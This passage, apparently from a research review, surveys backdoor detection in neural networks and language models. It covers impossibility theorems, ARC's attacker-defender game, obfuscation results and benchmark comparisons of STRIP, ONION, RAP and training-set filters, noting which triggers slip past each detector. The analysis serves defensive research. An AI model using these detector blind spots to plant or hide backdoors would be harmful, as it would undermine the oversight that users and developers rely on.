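Antlers are a small pattern that predicts the label "deer", so a filter that removes every shortcut from a small pattern to a label would also remove images of deer with antlers. To remove only what an attacker added, the filter would need information about who added what, which the images don't contain.

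*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a related theorem about whole datasets. The detector is given the training set and the exact distribution of clean data, and has to decide whether an attacker replaced some of the examples. If there are infinitely many possible inputs, every detector does no better than guessing on some combination of clean data and backdoor. If the number of possible inputs is finite, the training set needed for reliable detection grows roughly with the square root of that number. There are about 10<sup>1888</sup> possible MNIST images, so the detector would need around 10<sup>944</sup> training examples for a moderate error rate.

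The theorem assumes that backdoored data can overlap with clean data. If the two never overlap, a detector that knows the clean distribution can look for examples that clean data could not contain. A hat on a cat is therefore much harder to detect than a pattern of pixels that no camera would produce. Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector has to be designed, explicitly or not, with some kind of attacker in mind. They also observe that researchers test almost all defences only on backdoored models, so they don't report how often a defence raises a false alarm on a clean one.

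### The trigger as the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues looked for an assumption that an attacker could not break without weakening the attack. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the attacker's weaker trigger first.

A feature $\phi$ here is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains cat ears". Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average margin in favour of the training label, measured on left-out examples with the feature, when exactly $k$ of the training examples have it. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more such example:

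$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k).$$

If the margin on images with a red square is −2.00 when the training set has 100 such images and −1.95 when it has 101, the strength of the red square at $k=100$ is 0.05. Adding one more image with some sky in it would change the margin on images with sky much less.

Khaddaj and colleagues justify their assumption by noting that the trigger doesn't work when no training example contains it and does work when all the poisoned examples are present, so $g_\phi$ must rise steeply somewhere in between. This shows that the trigger is strong at some $k$, but not that it is strong at the particular $k$ where their method measures it, or that every natural feature is weaker there.

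To measure a feature's strength without knowing the trigger, the detector uses 100,000 small networks for each attack, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10. For every image, a linear model is fitted to predict a network's margin on that image from which other images were in its training set. Each weight estimates how much training on one image raises the margin on another. A feature's strength is approximately the average effect that images with the feature have on one another, minus the average effect that all other images have on them. The detector searches for the group of images with the largest difference.

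Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the poisoned images are the unique best group if the trigger is stronger than other features by a wide enough margin and the linear models are accurate enough. An exact search would take too long, so in practice they use a shortcut that the proof doesn't cover. They start from 1,000 random groups for each of several sizes, improve each group by swapping images, and score an image by how often it ends up in the final groups.

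The experiments tested the method on eight attacks, usually removing the 10% of images with the highest scores. The table gives the retrained network's accuracy on triggered images for four of the attacks, and high accuracy means the backdoor is gone. ISPL is an earlier filter that assumes poisoned examples don't help the model with clean ones.

| Attack and poisoned share of the training set | No filter | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | ISPL | Strongest feature |
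|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 20.2% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Wrong labels, 5% | 10.7% | 10.8% | 13.3% | Not reported | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| Correct labels, 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 51.2% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Correct labels, simpler attack, 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 52.3% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The new method kept this accuracy between 83% and 85% in all eight trials and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. ISPL did slightly better in six of the trials but failed on the attack in the last row. The filters that rely on separation in the representations, including SPECTRE, did badly on several attacks, although SPECTRE had done well in Hayase and colleagues' tests.

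The assumption failed in one trial with 5% of the data poisoned, and a defender would have had no warning. The networks were trained on half the training set, which already contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The measurement's AUROC was only 0.609, but it rose to 0.993 when Khaddaj and colleagues trained the networks on 30% of the data instead.

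### A game with a random trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) assumes nothing about what a trigger looks like, yet proves that a defender can often recognise one. This is compatible with the argument about hats because the defender has a supply of ordinary inputs, which a filter lacks, and because the attacker cannot choose the trigger. The paper, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), turns Christiano's informal contest between attacker and defender into a precise game in which all functions take a string of $n$ bits and return 0 or 1.

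1. The attacker, who knows the detector, chooses a distribution $\mathcal D$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from a class $\mathcal F$.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal F$. It must differ from $f$ on $x^*$, and it may differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs from $\mathcal D$.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender has to tell which.

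The defender gets a full description of the function and can run it on further inputs from $\mathcal D$. The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some detector wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker. Because the trigger comes from the same distribution as every other input, a detector that examined only the input would do no better than guessing, which wins half the time.

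In a small example, inputs have three bits, all eight inputs are equally likely, and the class contains eight functions, each of which returns 1 on a different input and 0 on the other seven. The attacker picks the function that returns 1 on 000 as the original, and a trigger drawn at random turns out to be 101. The only function in the class that differs from the original on 101 is the one that returns 1 there. The two functions differ on two of the eight inputs, 000 and 101, so the attacker can use the second function if $\varepsilon$ is at least 1/4.

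The defender's best plan is to flag an input whenever the function returns 1 on it. This catches the trigger 7/8 of the time, failing only when the trigger is 000. When the defender instead gets the original function and a random input, the function returns 1 only 1/8 of the time, so the defender wins 7/8 of those rounds too.

The attacker must choose the original function before seeing the trigger. Otherwise, the attacker could arrange for the defender to receive a random function from the class and an unrelated random input in both cases, so the defender could only guess. ARC made the trigger random to break this symmetry, not because real triggers are random.

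Now suppose the class contains all 256 functions on the eight inputs. The attacker picks a function at random and flips its value on the trigger. The result is again a random function, so the defender can only guess, even though the attacker changed the function's value on just one of the eight inputs.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension distinguishes these classes. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. The class of 256 functions has a VC dimension of 8. The class of eight functions has a VC dimension of 1, because none of its functions returns 1 on more than one input.

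Christiano and colleagues prove that if the defender has unlimited computing time, the VC dimension $d$ determines the best achievable confidence up to a constant factor:

$$\max\!\big(\tfrac12,\;1-15\,d\,\varepsilon\big)\;\le\;\text{best confidence}\;\le\;\max\!\big(\tfrac12,\;1-\tfrac12(d-1)\,\varepsilon\big).$$

When $d$ is 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the best detector wins between 98.5% and 99.95% of the time. If $\varepsilon$ rises to one in a thousand, the best detector wins at most 50.05% of the time.

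The detector in the proof labels about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs (200,000 in the example) with the function it received, learns a new function from them, and uses the new function to predict the output on the suspicious input. The chance that the original and backdoored functions differ on at least one of the random inputs is at most 20%, so the new function usually imitates the original. The detector repeats this many times with new samples and flags the suspicious input if most of the predictions disagree with the received function's output. A larger sample would make each prediction more accurate, but it would also be more likely to include an input on which the original and backdoored functions differ.

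For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. With a billion parameters, a guarantee of 95% would require $\varepsilon$ to be about three in a trillion. Two image classifiers trained separately to 93% accuracy almost certainly disagree on a far larger fraction of clean images than that. So if $f$ is the network that clean training would have produced, the guarantee doesn't apply to an ordinary poisoned network. The relearning detector might still work, because networks usually learn from far fewer examples than VC theory suggests, and ARC points out that a detector based on learning would benefit from this too.

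### Defenders with limited computing time

The detector in that proof takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also ask what a defender can do in polynomial time. They call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time detector can reach any desired confidence whenever $\varepsilon$ is below one over some polynomial in $n$ and $1/\delta$.

Any class that is efficiently PAC (probably approximately correct) learnable is also efficiently defendable. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, learn any function in the class to any desired accuracy from random examples. The proof replaces the slow algorithm with this one.

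A class of functions can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable, at least in a model of computation where programs can consult a random function. No efficient algorithm can learn a class of $2^n$ random functions. But any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no backdoored function close enough to the original, and a detector that never flags anything wins. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example is contrived, and they don't have a natural one.

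The class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits, for example, is not efficiently defendable if two common cryptographic assumptions hold. The first is that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The second is that efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exists, which scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with the same behaviour was the source. An attacker can then change a circuit on just one of its $2^n$ inputs and hide the change so well that no polynomial-time detector does noticeably better than guessing. Because $\varepsilon$ is so small, a defender with unlimited time would win almost every round, so the obstacle is purely computational.

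Circuits can express essentially anything that neural networks can, so no efficient detector is likely to work on every possible network. The theorem doesn't show that training ever produces a network for which detection is this hard. ARC thinks training is unlikely to produce this exact construction, but finds it much more plausible that a trained network is obscure in a looser sense.

### Rare paths through a decision tree

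One detector in the paper works differently from the others and is the closest to MAD. It applies to decision trees, which read one input bit at a time and branch on its value until they reach a leaf with the answer. When inputs are uniformly random, the detector only needs to check the depth of the leaf that the input reaches.

For trees with at most 100 leaves and a desired confidence of 95%, the detector flags any input that reaches a leaf reached by fewer than 0.05% of random inputs, which means a leaf at depth 11 or more. All such leaves together receive at most 5% of random inputs, so the FRR is at most 5%. Suppose the attacker's tree differs from the original on fewer than one input in four million. On the trigger, the two trees reach leaves with different answers, so they must differ on every input that reaches both leaves. At least one of the leaves must therefore be rare. The trigger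 is a random input, so it probably does not reach a rare leaf in the original tree and must therefore reach one in the backdoored tree.

For small decision trees, a defence that flags inputs whose internal states are rare on trusted inputs provably works. Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it uses how the function computed its answer and never runs the function on another input. The Mahalanobis distance is also used to flag internal states that are rare on trusted inputs.

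Detection without such assumptions can fail for Boolean formulas. Thomas Read found a formula that returns the wrong answer on exactly one input, the trigger, yet every gate in it receives every combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs. A detector that checked the gates one by one would find nothing rare. A logically equivalent formula has a part that is active on the trigger and almost no other inputs, so a detector that first rewrote the formula might succeed. By analogy, a baseline that finds nothing unusual in single activations hasn't ruled out an unusual mechanism. The Mahalanobis distance also uses correlations between activations, but only between pairs.

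### Trained networks and ordinary poisoning

The game is harder than practice in that it rules out triggers that look different from random clean inputs. Most real triggers do look different, and a baseline can benefit from this. For example, a stop sign with a yellow square is unusual before the network processes it. The game is easier than practice in that a real attacker can choose the trigger. ARC adds that relearning is an unsatisfying defence against a model that learned by itself to misbehave in rare situations, since training a new model the same way could produce the same behaviour.

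An ordinary attacker also has to get a network to learn the backdoored function from poisoned examples, rather than writing it directly. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that the obfuscation result therefore doesn't apply to attacks that work through training labels. If training on labelled examples teaches a network a rule for recognising triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could learn that rule with the same training procedure.

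Kaneko tested this on four language models from 2024, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the attacker used a secret rule to decide which lists were triggers. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in one particular position was large. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attackers' models told new triggers from other lists with 86–94% accuracy, and the defenders' models did so with 85–93% accuracy. In the other version, the rule depended on a weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Accuracy stayed at about 50% for both sides, although the attackers' models had largely memorised their training examples. This rule was too hard to learn, so the attacker had failed to install it.

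This result concerns reconstructing the whole rule, and the defender needs labelled triggers, which the MAD setting excludes. Kaneko also tried to get labels without knowing the rule, using an existing search method to propose likely triggers and recording how the backdoored model responded. This worked for triggers that combined up to eight strings, though longer combinations needed more examples, but it usually failed with ten. The paper therefore removes one reason for pessimism about poisoned models, but it doesn't prove that an efficient detector exists for a defender who has only clean inputs.

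A defender may also be able to correct the output without deciding whether the input is a trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is sometimes possible if the true labels have a suitable structure. For example, if the correct function is linear, its value at $x$ equals its value at $x+r$ minus its value at $r$. A defender can choose $r$ at random and compute the answer from the model's outputs at $x+r$ and $r$, which are each unlikely to activate the backdoor. Few practical tasks have labels with this kind of structure.

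*SpecGuard* (2026) introduces a detector for language models that resembles the relearning defence but takes almost no extra computation. Many systems speed up a large model by having a small one draft the next few words, which the large model then accepts or rejects. SpecGuard uses the pattern of acceptances and rejections to detect an active backdoor. The paper proves that stronger attacks are harder to hide, because acceptance depends on how far apart the two models' predictions are. The small model serves as the relearned function, so the comparison is less informative if the small model is also poisoned.

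## Comparisons on backdoored image classifiers

Keenan and colleagues compared a MAD detector with seven existing defences on backdoored image classifiers. Their detector makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how the loss on each input changes, measuring the loss against the model's original prediction. If the loss on a new input doesn't rise and fall with the losses on trusted inputs, the model probably processes the new input differently, and the detector flags it as anomalous.

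The models came from *BackdoorBench*, which supplies ready-made backdoored networks. All were 18-layer residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, German traffic signs (GTSRB) or Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). The main comparison covers 25 combinations of attack and dataset, each with 5% of the training data poisoned. STRIP and TeCo were the only competing methods that score individual inputs. The other five defences change the model, as ANP does by removing neurons.

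### Reading a DER score

The DER puts detectors and repaired models on one scale. For a detector whose false alarms count as errors, the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{DER}=\frac{1+A\,t-C\,r}{2}.$$

Here $A$ is the attack success rate without a defence, $t$ is the share of successful attacks that the detector flags, $C$ is the clean accuracy, and $r$ is the share of correctly classified clean inputs that the detector flags.

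Suppose the attack works 99% of the time and clean accuracy is 93%. A detector that flags 70% of attacks and 10% of clean inputs has a DER of (1 + 0.693 − 0.093)/2 = 0.80. A detector that flags 62% of attacks and 1% of clean inputs also has a DER of 0.80. If attacks are rare, the second detector is far more useful because it raises a tenth as many false alarms, but the DER doesn't reflect this difference.

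A DER of 0.5 means no benefit, but a detector with no benefit can also score higher. If a detector rejects every input, $t$ and $r$ are both 1, and the DER is $(1+A-C)/2$. On CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy is about 93%, this is at most about 0.53. On Tiny ImageNet, *BackdoorBench* reports a clean accuracy of only 57.81% for this network under normal training, so rejecting everything would score about 0.71 against an attack that nearly always works.

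### Results at 5% poisoning

Keenan and colleagues tested three online variants of their method. "Mean" averages an input's correlation with all trusted inputs. "CLC" averages within each class and keeps the highest class average. "CCCC" does the same with a measure that also penalises differences in the size of the losses. The offline variant also uses correlations among the test inputs.

| Dataset (number of attacks) | STRIP | TeCo | ANP | Mean | CLC | CCCC | Offline |
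|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (7) | 0.780 | 0.674 | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 (6) | 0.873 | 0.772 | 0.758 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| GTSRB (6) | 0.824 | 0.767 | 0.896 | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny ImageNet (6) | 0.863 | 0.832 | 0.593 | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 | 0.833 | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

STRIP, published in 2019, was the best of the seven existing defences overall. The best online variant, CCCC, beat it by 0.095 on average (p = 0.026 on a paired Wilcoxon signed-rank test). For the offline variant, the same test gave p = 0.00002.

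That p-value overstates the evidence for the online method. CCCC was the best of three variants, and multiplying the p-value by three to correct for this would raise it to 0.078. The 25 pairs also share attacks and datasets, so they aren't independent. STRIP scored higher than CCCC on 10 of them. About 61% of the total difference between the two methods comes from one attack, WaNet. Without WaNet, the averages are 0.882 for STRIP and 0.925 for CCCC.

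On Tiny ImageNet, STRIP beat two of the three online variants, but its lead is partly due to the DER. STRIP scored 0.707 on the Bpp attack and 0.711 on WaNet, about what it would get by rejecting every image. Mean and CLC both scored 0.500 on Bpp, so the search for their best thresholds apparently didn't include rejecting everything. If it had, CLC's average on Tiny ImageNet would be about 0.866, slightly above STRIP's 0.863.

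With only 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the average DER was 0.63 for the best online variant, 0.70 for the offline variant and 0.59 for the strongest existing defence. Some of the decline may come from backdoors that barely worked, because the DER can't exceed $(1+A)/2$, where $A$ is the attack's success rate. For example, an attack that works 40% of the time caps the DER at 0.70.

### STRIP's scores by attack

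STRIP's average conceals very large differences. On CIFAR-10, its score ranged from 0.975 on TrojanNN to 0.564 on Bpp and 0.500 on WaNet.

| Attack | Trigger | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanNN | Visible patch that strongly activates certain neurons | 0.975 | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| SSBA | Faint pattern, different for each image | 0.937 | 0.958 | 0.996 | 0.930 |
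| LF | Smooth, faint change to the whole image | 0.795 | 0.933 | 0.970 | 0.903 |
| Blended | Faint second picture over the image | 0.791 | 0.878 | 0.503 | 0.932 |
| Bpp | Slight change to the colour values | 0.564 | 0.882 | 0.977 | 0.707 |
| WaNet | Slight warping of the image | 0.500 | 0.599 | 0.500 | 0.711 |

(The seventh attack, SIG, appears only on CIFAR-10, where STRIP scored about 0.90.)

STRIP relies on the trigger surviving blending. The top and bottom rows are consistent with this, since a strong patch survives blending but a slight warp doesn't. WaNet defeated STRIP on every dataset, if we treat STRIP's scores on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as roughly those of a detector that rejects every input.

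The results in the middle rows are harder to predict. STRIP did very well here on SSBA, which other papers call ISSBA, although its AUROC on that attack was 0.498 in the SCALE-UP paper. Bpp was almost undetectable on CIFAR-10 but reached 0.977 on the traffic signs. How well a trigger survives blending seems to depend on the trained model as well as the trigger, so a defender couldn't predict it even from a description of the attack.

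### How fair the comparison is

Choosing thresholds to maximise the DER requires labelled attacks. The new method, STRIP and TeCo all had their thresholds chosen this way, but the five defences that change the model had no such tuning. Their scores come from BackdoorBench's public leaderboard, which uses default settings. A detector with an ideal threshold can't score below 0.5, because a threshold that flags nothing scores 0.5. Defences that change the model can score lower, and several did. ABL scored 0.020 on WaNet with traffic signs, which means that clean accuracy fell by 96 percentage points more than attack success did.

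The DER is also unfair to repair because it counts an attack as stopped whether the defence recovers the correct label or only rejects the input. Given a stop sign with a trigger, a repaired model may recognise the stop sign, whereas a detector can only reject the image. *BackdoorBench* has a separate measure, the robust improvement rate, that rewards a defence for recovering the correct label, but the comparison doesn't use it.

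The choice of attacks probably hurt STRIP's results. BackdoorBench classifies six of the seven triggers as invisible and spread over the whole image, and only TrojanNN's as a visible patch. Keenan and colleagues left out the patch from *BadNets*, which most defences handle well, because they couldn't reproduce its published attack success rates.

TeCo may also have been at a disadvantage, because the experimental details list only 5 types of corruption at 5 levels, whereas Liu and colleagues designed it with 15 types. But the timing table lists 75 classifications per image, which matches the original design, so it is unclear which version produced the scores.

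The new method, CLC, also had more clean data than STRIP. On CIFAR-10, it used 2,500 trusted images for comparison and another 2,500 to guide the changes to the weights, while STRIP blended each input with 100 clean images. CLC may not need so many, since in a test on the Blended attack it still had an AUROC of 0.988 with 50 trusted images for comparison. It was more sensitive to contamination, and its AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878 when 5% of the trusted images carried the trigger.

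STRIP took 3 ms per image, TeCo took 64 ms, and the new method took 120 ms, or about 15 ms with fewer changes to the weights. The new method's times are for processing thousands of images together. To check one image as it arrives, a defender would have to store every altered version of the model or regenerate them.

The most serious omission is the Mahalanobis distance, which Keenan and colleagues use in their language-model experiments but not here. Without it, the image results can't show whether the new method's extra computation is worthwhile.

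The offline result can't be compared directly with the baselines either, because none of them had access to the batch. On CIFAR-10, that batch contained 5,000 clean and 4,500 triggered images. The offline gain might be much smaller if only a few of the images had a trigger.

### Scores for the training-set filters

The comparison doesn't include spectral signatures or activation clustering, and a DER for test images would be a poor measure of filters for training data. Tamang (2026) reports recent scores for filtering in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*. Tamang added a small white square to CIFAR-10 training images, relabelled them, and trained five small residual networks for each amount of poison. On average, the backdoor worked on at least 91.7% of triggered images.

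| Poisoned share of the training set | Poisoned share of the target class | Spectral signatures, AUROC | Highest AUROC possible | Poisoned images found by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 0.96 | 91.6% |
| 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 0.85 | 96.0% |
| 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0.78 | 0% |

The experiment's design explains the second and fourth columns. Tamang replaces each spectral score with its percentile within the class, so the highest-scoring images in the nine clean classes rank as high as the poisoned ones. Even if every poisoned image outscored every clean image in its class, the AUROC at 5% would be only about 0.85. Most of the drop from 0.934 to 0.811 therefore comes from the percentile scoring, and spectral signatures worked nearly as well as they could have at both levels.

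Both filters failed at 10% poisoning because poisoned images then made up half of the target class. The class mean lay midway between the clean and poisoned images, so both got similar spectral scores. Activation clustering flagged nothing because Tamang's version ignores the smaller cluster if it holds more than 35% of the class, a rule meant to avoid false alarms on clean classes. With no poison, clustering raised no false alarms in three of the five models but flagged 3.0% and 3.5% of the images in the other two.

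Tamang didn't retrain the models after filtering, so the effect on the backdoor is unknown. At 1% poisoning, clustering missed about 42 of 500 poisoned images. Tran and colleagues had found that 57 were too few to reinstall a backdoor, so retraining would probably have removed it. The study has a single author and tests only one type of trigger, on networks with a clean accuracy of about 77%. But the explanation for the failure at 10% poisoning doesn't depend on these details.

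*BackdoorBench* found a similar pattern with more attacks. After filtering with either method and retraining, the attack success rate mostly rose as the poisoned share went from 0.1% to 10%. The paper attributes this to the filters missing more images when there are more to find. In CIFAR-10, about half of the target class is also poisoned at the 10% setting, which breaks the assumption that poisoned examples are a minority.

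The minority assumption fails sooner in datasets with many classes. GTSRB has 43, so an average class holds about 2.3% of the images. If an attacker poisons 5% of the dataset and gives all those images one label, they make up more than two thirds of that class. This may partly explain some poor results in older comparisons. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (2023), which proposed a rival method, activation clustering did well on CIFAR-10 but failed in most cases on GTSRB. In *PiDAn* (2022), which also proposed a rival method, spectral signatures removed less than 30% of the poisoned images from GTSRB and less than 50% from ImageNet, while activation clustering found at most 82.9% of poisoned images at an FRR of around 10%.

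### The same detector in other hands

STRIP's scores depend a lot on who runs it. In Gao and colleagues' tests, STRIP missed no triggered images on CIFAR-10 or GTSRB at an FRR of 1%. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021) reimplemented STRIP in *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* to compare it with their own method. Their method adds one small perturbation that changes the label of most clean images, then flags any image that keeps its label.

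| Dataset | STRIP: triggered images detected | STRIP: FRR | New method: triggered images detected | New method: FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 63.40% | 32.60% | 99.63% | 9.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.32% | 10.43% | 99.76% | 10.18% |
| GTSRB | 73.95% | 11.20% | 99.91% | 1.15% |

The detection rates alone make STRIP look better than it was in this trial, because its FRR was 10 to 30 times what Gao and colleagues allowed. Lowering the FRR to 1% could only have reduced the share of triggered images it caught. But a defender using STRIP chooses the FRR in advance, and nobody would choose 33%, so the threshold may have been badly set for at least one dataset.

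Xue and colleagues attribute this result to their triggers being so faint that blending wiped them out. That is plausible, and they evidently picked a setting that suited their own method. But faintness can't be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues used a 90% transparent trigger on CIFAR-10 and still detected almost all triggered images. The remaining difference presumably comes from the models and the choice of threshold.

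Newer detectors have the same problem. TED, which tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer, was originally tested on only four image attacks. *TED++*, which proposes a replacement for TED, reports that TED's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell below 0.7 when it had fewer than 100 clean images.

A fixed FRR at least removes the choice of threshold from such disputes. *IDEA* (2026) used a fixed FRR to test STRIP on agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface. It set each threshold on 1,000 clean steps to give an FRR of 1%, then tested on new steps. STRIP flagged 93.7% of steps with a patch trigger, at a measured FRR of 1.1%, but at most 16.9% with any other kind of trigger. *IDEA* had to adapt STRIP to these agents, which are not image classifiers, but Keenan and colleagues found the same pattern on images.

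SCALE-UP raised no alarms in the same test, a failure that an AUROC would not have shown. Its score can take only a few values, and the threshold needed for a 1% FRR was the highest of them, so no input could exceed it.

### Triggers that nobody planted

All of these tests use models with a planted backdoor. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* searched for triggers in 56 ordinary models downloaded from the internet, none of which showed signs of poisoning. It found 315, which it calls natural backdoors. In one ImageNet model, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the model assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to the same class.

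The researchers ran STRIP on 20 ImageNet models at a false rejection rate of 1%, with 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images, and counted a model as defended if the false acceptance rate was below 20%. STRIP defended 3 of the 20 models against small triggers that worked on images of any class, one against small triggers that worked on only one class, and none against triggers that changed the style of the whole image. Activation clustering failed on natural triggers too.

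According to the paper, this happens because natural triggers use features the model learned from ordinary data. When STRIP blends a triggered image with a clean one, similar features in the clean image can weaken the trigger's effect, whereas a planted patch is foreign to the data and tends to determine the prediction. Triggers built using three CIFAR-10 models mostly worked on more than 70% of images in models with different architectures, which supports this explanation by suggesting that the triggers came from the shared training data.

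It isn't obvious that a MAD detector should flag inputs with natural triggers. If the model responds to the trigger with the same features it uses for real members of the target class, the mechanism is arguably normal even though the input is unusual. The closest available test of the new method is on adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a clean model misclassify them. On a clean CIFAR-10 model, Keenan and colleagues' offline variant had an AUROC between 0.880 and 0.982 on four kinds of adversarial example. This is encouraging, but adversarial examples are usually tailored to one image, while a natural trigger works on many.

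## Comparisons on language models

STRIP averages the pixels of two photographs. Text has no equivalent operation, so perturbation tests for text had to alter the input in some other way. Three early attempts, STRIP-ViTA, ONION and RAP, all work on single words. They date from 2019 to 2021, when a typical target was a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative.

### Replacing, deleting and adding words

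*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) introduces STRIP-ViTA, which extends STRIP from images to text and audio. For text, it makes several copies of the input, replaces a fraction of the words in each, and flags the input if the model stays confident across the copies. At a preset FRR of 3%, the average FAR was 1.1% on text and 3.55% on audio.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) point out in *RAP* that STRIP-ViTA works best against an attacker who inserts several trigger words. Suppose it replaces 30% of the words. If a review contains three trigger words, all three disappear in only 2.7% of the copies, so nearly every copy still gets the attacker's label. If the review contains one trigger word, that word disappears in 30% of the copies, and the model's predictions for those are as uncertain as for copies of a clean review. Replacing fewer words would preserve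 the trigger, but it would also barely change clean reviews. The best share to replace also depends on text length, so it differs between datasets.

ONION looks for the trigger in the text itself. It uses perplexity, which is high when a language model gives a text a low probability. A stray word such as "cf" in the middle of a normal sentence raises the perplexity a lot. ONION deletes each word in turn and gives word $i$ the score

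$$f_i = p_0 - p_i,$$

where, as *MSDT* (2022) explains, $p_0$ is the perplexity of the whole sentence according to GPT-2 and $p_i$ is its perplexity without that word. If a sentence has a perplexity of 300 with "cf" and 90 without it, "cf" scores 210. An ordinary word might score 5. ONION removes the words that score above a threshold and passes the remaining text to the classifier. *MSDT* gives thresholds between −100 and 0, at which ONION would delete the ordinary word as well.

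ONION repairs inputs rather than flagging them, but *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) turns it into a detector by treating a large change in perplexity as a sign of a trigger. In both versions, the word scores don't depend on the suspect model. ONION finds unusual text, so it is an ordinary anomaly detector, not a mechanistic one.

RAP, from Yang and Lin's team, adds a word. The defender first chooses a label to protect, such as "not spam", and a rare word. They then adjust the numbers that represent this word inside the model until adding it to clean inputs lowers the probability of the protected label by a moderate amount, for example 0.1. The score of a new input $x$ is

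$$\delta(x) = p(x) - p(x+\hat t\,),$$

where $p$ is the probability of the protected label and $\hat t$ is the added word. A clean review might drop from 0.95 to 0.80, for a score of 0.15, while a triggered one drops from 0.99 to 0.98. RAP flags inputs with low scores, and for an FRR of 1% the threshold is the first percentile of the scores on clean validation inputs. The added word must not be too strong, or it would lower the probability on triggered inputs too.

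The premise held well for the triggers used at the time. When Yang and colleagues added a one-word trigger to strings of random words, a backdoored classifier built on BERT, a 2018 language model, gave 99.56% of them the attacker's label. They then compared the three tests on BERT classifiers for reviews (IMDB, Yelp and Amazon) and offensive posts (Twitter and Jigsaw). The trigger was either a rare word or a natural-sounding sentence. The table gives the FAR at an FRR of about 1%.

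| Dataset | STRIP, word | STRIP, sentence | ONION, word | ONION, sentence | RAP, word | RAP, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.88% | 27.78% | 7.72% | 99.23% | 0.20% | 1.35% |
| Yelp | 31.38% | 31.02% | 3.46% | 99.53% | 0.00% | 0.07% |
| Amazon | 5.08% | 1.37% | 4.76% | 100.00% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Twitter | 10.75% | 29.85% | 52.20% | 93.58% | 0.00% | 0.03% |
| Jigsaw | 72.84% | 82.81% | 27.66% | 98.68% | 0.00% | 0.08% |

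Averaged over three attacks, the third of which changes only the model's representation of the trigger word, STRIP missed 35% of triggered inputs. That is far more than the 1.1% reported in the STRIP paper, although the FRR in that paper was three times as high. It isn't clear why STRIP did so much better on Amazon reviews than on Yelp reviews, since the texts are similar.

ONION missed nearly every sentence trigger, because adding a fluent sentence hardly changes the text's perplexity. It did reasonably well on single-word triggers in reviews but much worse on those in offensive posts. According to Yang and colleagues, insults are also rare words, so ONION deletes them along with the trigger. With the insult gone, the classifier labels the post inoffensive, as the attacker wanted.

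RAP was clearly the best of the three, with a FAR of at most 1.35% in 14 of 15 cases and 9.67% in the other. It also takes only two predictions per input, while ONION computes a perplexity for every word, or more than 200 for an IMDB review. But RAP needs access to the weights and a label to protect, and a chatbot that writes free text has no such label.

### Triggers made of meaning

Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a message shows that the user is a software engineer. The trigger is a fact about the user, so an attacker doesn't have to add an odd word that ONION could find. When STRIP replaces words at random, it may remove this fact, and the model then behaves normally on the altered copy. The fact may survive if the message mentions the job in several ways, so STRIP's performance would depend on each message's wording.

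RAP might still work if the trigger overrides the rest of the input. Yang and colleagues argue that their analysis also covers triggers that vary between inputs, provided each one has this effect. But a model that infers the user's job from context has to combine many words, and there is no obvious reason why adding one more word should affect that inference less than it affects an ordinary judgement.

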